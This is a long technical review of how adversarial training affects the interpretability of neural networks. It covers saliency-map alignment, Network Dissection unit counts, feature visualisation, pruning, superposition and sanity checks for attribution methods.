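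The trained networks had perceptually aligned gradients, as judged by eye, and were substantially more robust than standard ones. Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, and better results than adversarial training when there was little training data. Networks with more closely aligned gradients were also more robust. When Ganz and colleagues added their term to adversarial training and to a related method called TRADES, robustness rose further, by at most 5.25%. *DeepDefense* (2025) similarly proposes aligning gradients with features layer by layer to make networks robust.

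The experiments show that robust training is not the only route to both properties, but there is a simpler explanation than a likeness to human vision. Consider the targets $r_y - x$ with a fixed representative for each class. If a network matched them exactly, in length as well as direction, its scores would be

$$f_y(x) = -\tfrac12\lVert x-r_y\rVert^2 + c_y = \langle x, r_y\rangle - \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

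The term $-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear classifier that compares the image with one template per class. This classifier has no sharp, high-frequency sensitivity that an attack could exploit. A real network matches only the direction of the targets, and only approximately, but training may still make it behave in a similarly smooth way. The targets may therefore produce robustness because they are simple, whether or not people find them meaningful.

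The claim that image-like gradients imply robustness also cannot hold for every possible network. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding the same function to all class scores can give one score almost any gradient without changing any prediction. A fragile network could therefore have a saliency map that resembles the input. Noack and colleagues' loss constrains only the gradient of the correct class, so such a shared function could in principle satisfy it. Ganz and colleagues' loss rules out that solution by giving each class a different target. Their results concern the networks that this kind of training produces, and in those networks image-like gradients do appear to be linked to robustness.

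### Newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which slide filters across the image. Nourelahi and colleagues left out vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. Ganz and colleagues included them, and their alignment term made vision transformers trained from scratch more robust than adversarial training did.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resemblance between gradient and image could rank 38 models by robustness without any attack. The models included ordinary classifiers, models that combine vision and language, and models that answer questions about pictures. The method computes the loss gradient, keeps only the signs of its values, and finds edges in both the gradient and the photograph. A model's score is how well the two sets of edges coincide, averaged over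 ten images.

The score and a strong attack ranked about 84% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 96–97% in a group of 13 classifiers, 12 of them ResNets, but 70–76% among the models that answer questions. When Wang and colleagues moved the gradient values to random positions, average agreement fell from 84% to 62%, so most of the information lies in the spatial pattern.

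The test images were portraits and photographs of places, chosen without regard to the models' tasks. ImageNet has no class for faces, yet the more robust an ImageNet classifier was, the more closely edges in its gradients matched edges in the portraits. This supports the link between robustness and image-like gradients, but it also makes those gradients harder to interpret as explanations, because a gradient that follows the outline of a face does not show that the network has recognised a face.

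Vision transformers fit the pattern less well. Within groups of similar architecture, agreement was 98% for the 12 ResNets and 100% for small groups of ConvNeXt and Swin models. Swin is a transformer that, like a convolutional network, processes nearby regions together. Agreement was between 78% and 91% for plain vision transformers, and between 87% and 94% for a variant called XCiT. The gradients of these models looked fragmented and often showed the boundaries between patches. The exact percentages mean little, because every group except the ResNets contained only two to five models, and Wang and colleagues chose the best settings for each group separately. One transformer ranked as the most robust of seven vision-language models under the attack, but usually fifth by the gradient score.

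Adversarial training also seems to bring newer models closer to human perception on a measure that doesn't involve gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests CLIP and DINO models before and after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The models had to choose which of two images is more similar to a third. Without further training on this task, the fine-tuned versions matched people's choices more often. This result supports Tsipras and colleagues' guess that robustness makes a network's vision more human-like, but it doesn't show that these models have clearer saliency maps. The evidence that robustness makes gradients look like the image is also weaker for plain vision transformers than for convolutional networks.

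## Training methods compared by their hidden units

Adversarial training makes the saliency maps of convolutional networks clearer by most measures. It also changes which concepts the hidden units match and how reliably they match them. Researchers who look at different parts of this change have reached opposite conclusions about whether it makes the units more interpretable.

### Which concepts robust units match

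Chen and colleagues trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet to be robust to alterations with a Euclidean length of up to 3, and compared these versions with the standard ones. They ran Network Dissection on 1,152 units in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50, from both early and late layers.

The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors than the standard one and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. ResNet-50 changed in the same directions. The percentage increases for colour detectors are large because they start from small numbers. The standard ResNet-50, for example, had only 127. Chen and colleagues estimated the overall shift towards colours and textures at about 11% of the units in AlexNet, 15%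 in GoogLeNet and 10% in ResNet-50. The shift was often larger in the later layers, where standard networks have most of their object detectors.

The mix of objects changed too. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Sky and ceilings count as objects in Broden, although they are mostly large, even areas, so the category totals understate the move towards simple patterns.

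The comparison shows which kind of concept the units match best, but not how many units match a concept well, so it doesn't show that robust networks have fewer interpretable units overall. Chen and colleagues labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, and they mention no minimum, whereas Bau and colleagues required an IoU above 0.04. Without a cut-off, every unit gets a label, so both networks have the same total, and each extra colour unit means one unit fewer in some other category.

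Chen and colleagues also counted all the concepts that each unit matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. In AlexNet, standard units matched an average of 26.07 concepts and robust units 22.43, and ResNet-50 showed a similar difference. The pictures that most activated the units also suggest that robust units respond to a narrower range of patterns. In the standard AlexNet, a fourth-layer unit labelled "striped" also responded to curly patterns and a fifth-layer one to dog faces, while the robust AlexNet's "striped" units responded more exclusively to edges, bars, grids and zebras.

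Judged by this experiment, the robust AlexNet is less interpretable to someone who wants units that stand for dogs and wheels, but more interpretable to someone who worries about polysemantic units.

The evidence for the second verdict is weaker than the evidence for the first. The difference is only 14%, and the cut-off of 0.01 is a quarter of the usual one. Broden's concepts also overlap, so a unit can match several without being ambiguous. For example, a unit that responds only to dogs will share pixels with regions marked "head", "leg" and "brown". Sky has no parts to overlap with, so some of the drop could come from units switching from dogs to sky without becoming more selective.

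### Recognising shapes with fewer object units

Chen and colleagues found that robust networks rely more on the shapes of objects than standard networks do, even though they have fewer object units. They used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, standard networks classified by shape about 25% of the time and robust networks about 67%.

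Tests on other altered photographs led to the same result. Chen and colleagues started with images that both the standard and the robust ResNet-50 classified correctly, then turned the objects into silhouettes. The robust network recognised 22% of them and the standard one 4%. When they cut the images into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps texture, the robust network recognised 34% and the standard one 58%.

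The robust network evidently still recognises objects, so a count of object units must be missing something. One possible reason is that Broden has no concepts for outlines or single lines, so a unit that detects part of an outline gets the nearest available label, which may be a texture. For example, the first-layer unit labelled "striped" in the robust AlexNet responds to edges. Chen and colleagues suggest adding simple lines and silhouettes to the concepts in Network Dissection.

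They also dissected a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which an algorithm repaints every photograph with the textures of a random style. Its training included no adversarial examples, but it classified images by shape 81% of the time, and it too had more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units than the standard network. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, the network went back to classifying images by texture about 80% of the time, and it gained object and part units while losing texture units.

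Training against attacks is therefore not the only method that leads to a loss of object units. Many object units in standard networks may detect their objects largely by texture, with a dog unit responding partly to fur, and such units may become less useful when texture is unreliable. This is a guess, because Network Dissection only checks where a unit is active, not which property of the region activates it.

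To find out which units the networks use for shape and which for texture, Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and reclassified the mixed pictures. A unit's Shape score is the number of pictures that the network had classified by shape but labelled differently with the unit off. Its Texture score is the same count for pictures classified by texture. The AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled" scored 18 for shape and 22 for texture, so it helps with both. A unit labelled "cobwebbed", which responds to fur, scored 3 for shape and 17 for texture. On average, the texture units of the standard AlexNet had Texture scores almost twice as high as their Shape scores, while in the robust AlexNet the two were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust units are general detectors of simple features, biased towards neither shape nor texture.

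The scores are raw counts, though, and the two networks classified different numbers of pictures by shape and by texture. The standard AlexNet classified almost three pictures by texture for every one by shape. A unit that mattered equally for both would have a Texture score nearly three times its Shape score, so a ratio of two suggests that these units matter slightly more for shape, relative to the pictures available. The robust AlexNet classified nearly twice as many pictures by shape as by texture, so equal scores suggest that its texture units matter more for texture. After adjusting for this, the scores don't support the conclusion that robust units matter equally for shape and texture, but they still support the simpler point that a unit with a texture label can be important for recognising shapes.

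### Colour units and class units

Khan and colleagues found a similar shift with another dataset and another way of labelling units. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They then used CLIP-Dissect to label the units in the last group of convolutional layers:

| Label | Units in the standard network | Units in the robust network |
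|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 2 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

CLIP-Dissect tends to name objects when a colour would be more accurate, so the 30 colour units are unlikely to be an artefact of the method. The two networks had similar kinds of units early in training and began to diverge after the fifth pass through the data. Khan and colleagues suggest that objects and scenes depend on fine detail, which the attack can disturb more easily than colours.

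Khan and colleagues think the loss of high-level concepts may explain why accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.3% to 83.4%. But they also see the robust network's units as more general and less tied to the training task, which could explain why robust networks often adapt well to new tasks. The missing units for dogs, cars and cats also matter less because these are three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A "dog" unit just before the output of a classifier that has a dog class is easy to name, but knowing its name adds little to knowing the predicted label.

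Their experiment with medical images also shows that a loss of object units need not be a defect. They further trained an ImageNet-trained 34-layer ResNet to diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The share of units for objects and scenes fell, while the share for textures and materials stayed level or rose. Signs of the disease include small dots and changes in texture, so a doctor would hope to find texture units in the network.

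### What pruning does to the count

Robust networks also differ from standard ones in accuracy, which alone can affect the number of detectors. The clearest evidence comes from pruning, which removes a network's less important weights. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning might expose a simpler network with more nameable units, squeeze several concepts into the same units, or make no difference.

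They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They left the number of units unchanged, so the pruned network had as many units that could become detectors as the original. After each round, they dissected 2,048 units in the last group of layers, with an IoU cut-off of 0.05.

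In all three networks tested, pruning left the number of detectors about level until only 16.8% of the weights remained. The number then declined gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy also began to fall. Detectors for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. After 89% of the weights had been removed, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of these still matched the same concept. Pruning never increased the number of detectors, so a network with fewer connections is not necessarily easier to interpret.

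The robust ResNet-50 in Chen and colleagues' study was 18 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. Some of its object units may therefore be missing because of its lower accuracy, as in a heavily pruned network, rather than its resistance to attacks.

Khan and colleagues also studied pruning. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed 40% of its weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and counted the interpretable units before training again. The count rose over successive rounds, even though the remaining weights were all at their initial random values. The new units mainly detected colours, and the number of texture units fell.

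Khan and colleagues' explanation is that the choice of which weights to remove preserves some of what the network learned in the previous round, so the networks were not entirely random. Still, a random mixture of the red, green and blue values in a picture already responds more to some colours than to others, so a unit can probably become a colour detector with very little learning. That is a reason to be less impressed by the robust network's 30 colour units. They may be good detectors, but their number is weak evidence of how much of the network's behaviour a researcher can explain.

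### Training for a wider range of concepts

If nameable units are desirable, one can train for them directly. Khan and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a network for covering many concepts. Using CLIP, they represented each concept $a$ by a list of numbers $f(a)$ and each unit $j$ by a list $u_j$, which is a mixture of the lists for the concepts that the unit matches. The added term is

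$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\min_j \lVert u_j - f(a)\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of concepts. For each concept, the formula takes the distance to the nearest unit, and $d$ is the average of these distances. It is low when every concept has at least one unit close to it. They tried this on networks trained to recognise scenes:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Interpretable units | $d$ |
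|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 47.48 | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with the added term | 48.33 | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.12 | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, with the added term | 49.32 | 361 | 0.27 |

Accuracy rose slightly and concept coverage improved in both networks. But the number of interpretable units rose by 39% in the ResNet-18 and fell by 34% in the ResNet-50. Khan and colleagues present the increase as a success and don't discuss the decrease.

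The formula may explain this result. It counts only the unit nearest to each concept, so additional units for the same concept have no effect. The ordinary ResNet-50 had five times as many interpretable units as the ordinary ResNet-18, and many were probably duplicates, which the added term did nothing to preserve. If so, the same training method can change the number of interpretable units and the range of concepts they cover in opposite directions.

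### Feature visualisations of robust units

The claim that adversarial training improves hidden units is based mainly on feature visualisation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) visualised single units in the layer just before the class scores in standard and robust ResNet-50s, starting from random noise or from a photograph.

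Optimising an image to activate a hidden unit in a standard network usually produced a picture that looked meaningless or much like the starting image. Researchers normally add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but these make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues used no such constraints, yet the robust network's units still gave recognisable patterns, and a given unit gave the same pattern from different starting images. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so it was not just an artefact of the optimisation. By stopping the optimisation early, the researchers could add a feature such as "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph while leaving the rest recognisable.

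A second experiment looked at all the units in the layer together. Let $R(x)$ be the list of their activations for an image $x$. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and searched for the alteration $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

In a standard network, the altered image had nearly the same activations as $x_2$ but still looked like $x_1$. In a robust network, it came to look like $x_2$, even when $x_2$ belonged to a class absent from the network's training data. When $\delta$ was limited to a small size, the altered image's activations in the robust network could not get close to those of $x_2$.

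The second experiment reveals a problem that counting detectors does not. If two pictures that look nothing alike can produce the same activations, a list of the active units and their names does not reliably describe what is in the picture. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robust networks come closer to the ideal of a layer that encodes recognisable features.

Some AI safety researchers take this work as strong evidence that adversarial training makes the inside of a network easier to understand. They argue, in part, that standard networks use patterns that help predict the label but that people can't make sense of. If that is right, nobody could fully explain a standard network by naming its units. The researchers acknowledge that Engstrom and colleagues did not use the visualisations for any practical task.

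Engstrom and colleagues judged the feature visualisations by eye and did not count how many units gave a recognisable picture, although later experiments did have people judge the units of a robust ResNet-50. Other researchers have manipulated feature visualisations, so a unit with a clear picture may not respond to what the picture shows. The optimisation follows the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which is the same kind of gradient that makes up a saliency map. Anything that removes noise from gradients should therefore also improve the visualisations, even if the unit's response to ordinary photographs stays the same.

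The first layer of a robust network may block some of the noise. Chen and colleagues found that noise added to a photograph passed through to the first-layer activation maps of the standard AlexNet, while the smoother filters of the robust AlexNet blocked it. The average roughness they measured was lower in the robust versions of AlexNet (64 versus 110) and GoogLeNet (23 versus 37). It was slightly higher in the robust ResNet-50 (20.0 versus 18.4), although the earliest filters were smoother there too, so smooth filters can't be the whole explanation.

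### Units that respond to the wrong thing under attack

A stricter test of a unit is whether its name remains correct when someone tries to fool the network. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten altered copies of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each meant to make AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 mistake the picture for a chosen wrong class. They then compared the ordinary and altered images that most activated each unit.

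One unit in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. In altered images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network now mistook for birds, but not to real birds. Across the networks, the more specific and high-level a unit's apparent meaning was, the more its response to altered images followed the attack's target class instead of the picture's content. Dong and his co-authors conclude that these units respond to patches that help tell the classes apart, rather than detecting objects, and that an attacker can imitate a patch's effect with changes nobody sees.

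They then trained the three networks further with the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x^*,y) + \beta\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $x^*$ an altered copy of the image $x$, $y$ the correct label and $\phi$ the list of activations in the last convolutional layer. The first two terms amount to adversarial training on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. The third, which they call a consistency loss, penalises any difference between the activations for an image and for its altered copy. After this training, the ordinary and altered images that activated a unit showed similar things. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 2 and 5 percentage points.

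This result is less surprising than it may seem, because the test is partly another measure of robustness. The last convolutional layer determines the class scores, so an attack that changes the label must also change how some of that layer's units respond. A network trained to resist attacks will have fewer such failures, and the third term trains directly for the property that the test measures. Dong and his co-authors also did not train a network without the third term, so their results do not show how much adversarial training achieves by itself.

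A shorter paper of the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), repeats the exercise with Network Dissection. It gives the share of units that match a concept in each category, for ordinary and for altered Broden images. Adding up the categories gives these totals:

| Network | Ordinary images, standard / robust (%) | Altered images, standard / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.7 / 42.2 | 28.6 / 35.2 |
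| VGG-16 | 62.4 / 64.6 | 13.0 / 40.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.5 / 69.8 | 12.2 / 26.7 |

Here the total number of units that match a concept can change, because some units match nothing. On ordinary images, it was higher for the robust version of all three networks, so by this count, this form of adversarial training makes networks more interpretable. Most of the gain comes from textures. In ResNet-18, for example, the share of texture units rose from 12.7% to 21.3%. Crowdworkers in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted texture labels far less often than object labels, so most of the additional units are of the least reliable kind.

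With adversarial training, the share of object units fell slightly in AlexNet and from 34.6% to 30.9% in VGG-16. In ResNet-18 it stayed at 33.8%, even though the robust model was 12 percentage points less accurate than the standard one.

On altered images, the claim that robust units stay consistent holds up well for VGG-16 but poorly for object units in ResNet-18. Under attack, 17.4% of the robust VGG-16's units still matched objects, compared with 6.4% of the standard network's. In ResNet-18 the figures were 6.8% and 6.1%, so adversarial training hardly protected its object units. About three quarters of ResNet-18's improvement came from texture units.

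Colour units made up at most 0.4% of the units in any of these networks, whereas Chen and colleagues saw them double and Khan and colleagues found 30 of them. Dong and colleagues trained with a weaker, one-step attack and mixed in ordinary images, which may have produced a milder shift. The cut-off could also matter, because a unit for a very common colour can't reach it under Network Dissection's usual settings.

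### Why the verdicts differ

Differences in training explain some of the disagreements between these studies, but not the main one. Chen and colleagues took their adversarial training settings from earlier work, including Engstrom and colleagues' paper. In a ResNet-50, the layer that Engstrom and colleagues visualised consists of the averages of the last activation maps, and Chen and colleagues dissected those maps, among others. The two groups therefore examined corresponding units in networks trained in much the same way, but Chen and colleagues reported fewer objects and parts, while Engstrom and colleagues reported features that people recognise more easily.

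Both findings can be right, because Engstrom and colleagues asked whether people could recognise a unit's pattern, while Chen and colleagues asked which category it belonged to. Stripes, for example, are recognisable, but Network Dissection lists them as a texture, so a robust unit that gives a clear picture of stripes adds to the texture count.

The three kinds of test also use different images. A unit in a standard network might respond to dogs in nearly all ordinary photographs, but also to a photograph of a bus that has been altered very slightly. Network Dissection uses only ordinary photographs, so it counts the unit as a dog detector. Feature visualisation searches all possible images and is likely to find the alteration, which looks like noise, so the unit would probably fail that test. It also fails Dong and colleagues' test, because it responds to the altered bus. A robust unit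 that responds to red however the image is altered would pass both of these tests, but Network Dissection would count it only as another detector for one of eleven colours.

The choice of test depends on how the units' names will be used. A dog unit that an attacker could fool is good enough for describing how a network handles ordinary photographs. But using the units to check the network, for instance to notice when it is about to make a mistake, requires names that are accurate in unusual cases too. The robust network's simpler units may be more useful for that purpose than the standard network's dog units.

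### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Nearly all of these tests measure single units, so they would miss an object concept that a robust network encodes as a direction across several units. In theory, adversarial training should affect such directions, because in superposition the directions for different concepts overlap and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.2 with the directions for 100 other features. Adding 0.1 of each makes a change of total length 1, because $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$. But it raises the reading for "dog" by $100\times 0.1\times 0.2 = 2$, twice as much as a change of the same length to the dog feature itself.

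*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in very small artificial networks, vulnerability to attack rises with the number of features per dimension. In a replication, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds a correlation of about 0.99 between the two. If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training might reduce superposition and leave each unit with fewer concepts, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding of fewer concepts per unit. The 2022 paper briefly tries adversarial training for this purpose but does not pursue it because of the cost, and it makes no firm claim about how much superposition matters in real networks. The correlation could also arise because a network that has learned more features gives an attacker more features to work with.

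*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare standard and robust networks directly, though in a language model. Elimadi fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, either normally or with attacks on the vectors that represent the words, then trained autoencoders with 12,288 latents on one layer of each model. The robust model's activations were slightly easier to reconstruct, with 2.65% lower error. When the models had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, 1,196 latents were active at the relevant words in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. Both models got more than 99% of these sentences right, so failure at the task does not explain the robust model's lower count.

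Elimadi also tested whether simpler activations mean a simpler computation, by looking for the smallest set of connections in each model that would reproduce most of its performance on the task. To recover 70% of the performance, the standard model needed 512 connections and the robust one 1,000. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 95% the standard model needed 16,000 while the robust one needed only 2,000. Elimadi tested a coarse grid of sizes, so the tie at 85% is only approximate, but the robust model's advantage at 90% and above also appeared with other attack strengths and with a different collection of text. The robust model was therefore much easier to analyse for a nearly complete account of how it does the task, but not for a rough one.

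It isn't clear how far this carries over to vision. Elimadi summarises earlier work in which robust models represented fewer features, mostly dropping those that attackers could exploit, but he also cites a finding that adversarial training can expand the set of features. He counted latents without checking whether they match concepts that people have names for. A similar experiment on a robust ResNet-50, with labelled latents, could show whether the network still represents dogs and cats along directions that don't align with any single unit, or has largely replaced those concepts with colours and stripes.

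## Interventions that test whether either measure tracks what the model uses

Researchers test whether a network's predictions depend on the highlighted pixels or the named unit by changing, for example, the weights, the training labels, the pixels or the unit's activation, and checking whether the explanation or the prediction changes as it should. These tests are needed because neither input-gradient alignment nor a label from Network Dissection shows that the predictions depend on those pixels or that unit.

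### Maps that survive random weights

A map can resemble an image without depending on a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data and no model, yet its output for an ImageNet photograph looks strikingly like some attribution maps for the same photograph. Unlike resemblance to the image, faithfulness is a relation between the map and the model, so a test of faithfulness has to change the model.

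"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the test randomises the weights in 17 steps, from the output back towards the pixels, until no learned weights remain. The paper also randomises one layer at a time, and repeats the test on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

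The tests covered plain gradients, Grad-CAM, and several methods that produce cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heat map. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient value by the value of its pixel.

| Map | With random weights | Result |
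|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Pass |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed | Fail |

The mixed result comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their products are zero whatever the gradient, and the shape of the digit appears even if the gradient is pure noise. For the Inception network, the outline of a bird was still visible after the learned weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation between the maps from before and after fell to about zero almost at once, but only when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values, which many displays leave out.

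Input-gradient alignment is less prone to this error, although it uses the same products. Its numerator is the absolute value of their sum, and with a random gradient the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The alignment is then typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its maximum for an image with $d$ values, or about 1/388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A person looking at the products could still see the bird.

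In the second test, Adebayo's group shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such networks do no better than guessing on new images. Their plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, and their Grad-CAM heat maps were more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a digit. An analyst could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

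### How much the randomisation test proves

A program could pass the randomisation test by using the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printing the resulting noise as a map, since changing the weights would change the noise completely. Passing therefore shows only that the map depends on the weights. Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between a transformer's maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A low correlation is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient.

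Failure is also open to a reply, because the architecture of a convolutional network can produce edges by itself. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A one-dimensional version shows how it works. Suppose a long row of pixels has brightness 5 up to some point and 1 after it, and the filter has the weights $(-1, 1, 1)$. At each position, the filter subtracts the pixel on the left from the sum of the pixel itself and the one on the right. The result is positive everywhere except at the first dark pixel, where it is $-5+1+1=-3$ and the ReLU sets it to zero. Around the edge, the brightness and the gradient of the total are:

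| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This filter is untrained, and its exact gradient still marks the edge. Faithful maps of two different networks could therefore look somewhat alike because both networks respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture. They reject such maps only for tasks that require more than information about the architecture, such as finding faults in a trained model.

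For guided backpropagation, a separate argument explains the failure. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters, and $v_i$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at this patch to a class score. The patch's contribution to the plain gradient is

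$$\sum_{i:\,\langle w_i,y\rangle>0} v_i\,w_i ,$$

because the ReLU blocks every filter with a negative response. The weights $v_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation replaces it with

$$\sum_{i:\,\langle w_i,y\rangle>0} \max(v_i,0)\,w_i .$$

No term now has a negative weight, and every filter in the sum has a positive inner product with the patch $y$. The parts of the filters orthogonal to $y$ cancel on average, which leaves a multiple of $y$. Adding up the patches gives back the picture. The result is the same whichever class score is used, because the positive parts of random weights have the same average for every class.

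The averaging works only with enough filters, and smaller patches need fewer. Around a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The effect largely disappears without local filters. When each hidden neuron took in the whole image, 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

In a trained network, the filters block some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, and that part hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues made maps of 10,000 ImageNet images, each for two randomly chosen classes, and found that the two plain gradients differed far more than the two guided maps. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient changed markedly, but the guided map stayed almost the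 same, and it is hard to see how such a map could explain both labels. The plain gradient's change is weak evidence in its favour, since a noisy gradient may change after any small alteration.

These results do not refute plain gradients or show that the clear gradients of robust models are an artifact. Those gradients come from ordinary backpropagation, which lacks the step that recovers the image in Nie and colleagues' argument. The same architecture with standard weights gives a noisy map, so the outlines in the robust model's map must come from its weights. This does not establish whether the model uses the outlined pixels.

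### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining avoids the Deletion score's problem of testing a network on unfamiliar pictures. A researcher blanks out pixels in every training and test image according to the map, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues used this method and found that plain gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. At least in standard networks, then, plain gradients fail this test even though they pass the weight test.

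Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, extended the method and compared standard with robust networks. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient and made two versions of the dataset. One kept only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent. They trained a new network of the same architecture on each version and calculated

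$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% \;-\; \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\% .$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with large ones.

The standard ResNets had negative scores whenever $k$ was below 40%, both on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. Among the simpler, fully connected networks, the standard one had a positive score on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but was mostly no better than chance on Fashion MNIST. The robust networks scored well above the standard ones on all four datasets, by roughly 10–30% on SVHN with $k=10\%$. Training against larger alterations raised the score further.

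Shah and colleagues got the same results with loss gradients, so the objection that one can shift all class scores together does not undermine their findings. They also got the same results when they replaced pixels with random noise instead of zeros. But when they ranked pixels by signed gradient values, neither standard nor robust networks passed.

The method assumes that the retrained network uses the same features as the original, which may be false. The mask could also reveal the class, because the gradient comes from the predicted class's score, and a new network might learn to recognise the class from the positions of the remaining pixels. A firmer answer requires images in which the relevant pixels are known in advance.

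### Planted features

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, called BlockMNIST. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines that is the same for both classes. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

Standard and robust networks trained on these images both reached 99.99% accuracy. The patch carries no information about the class, and blanking it out changed almost no predictions. This is evidence, independent of any map, that the networks rely little on the patch. A map that ranks pixels by their relevance to the prediction should therefore highlight the digit, not the patch.

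In both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Input-gradient alignment would be a poor test here because it also increases when a gradient resembles irrelevant parts of the image.

The BlockMNIST result is the best evidence that the gradients of robust networks do more than trace edges. The patch is full of lines, so an edge detector would highlight it along with the digit. The robust network's gradients leave out these lines, which never affect the class. However, Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of robust ImageNet classifiers follow the edges of faces, which are not among their classes. BlockMNIST is a much easier case than ImageNet, with two classes and an irrelevant pattern that is always the same.

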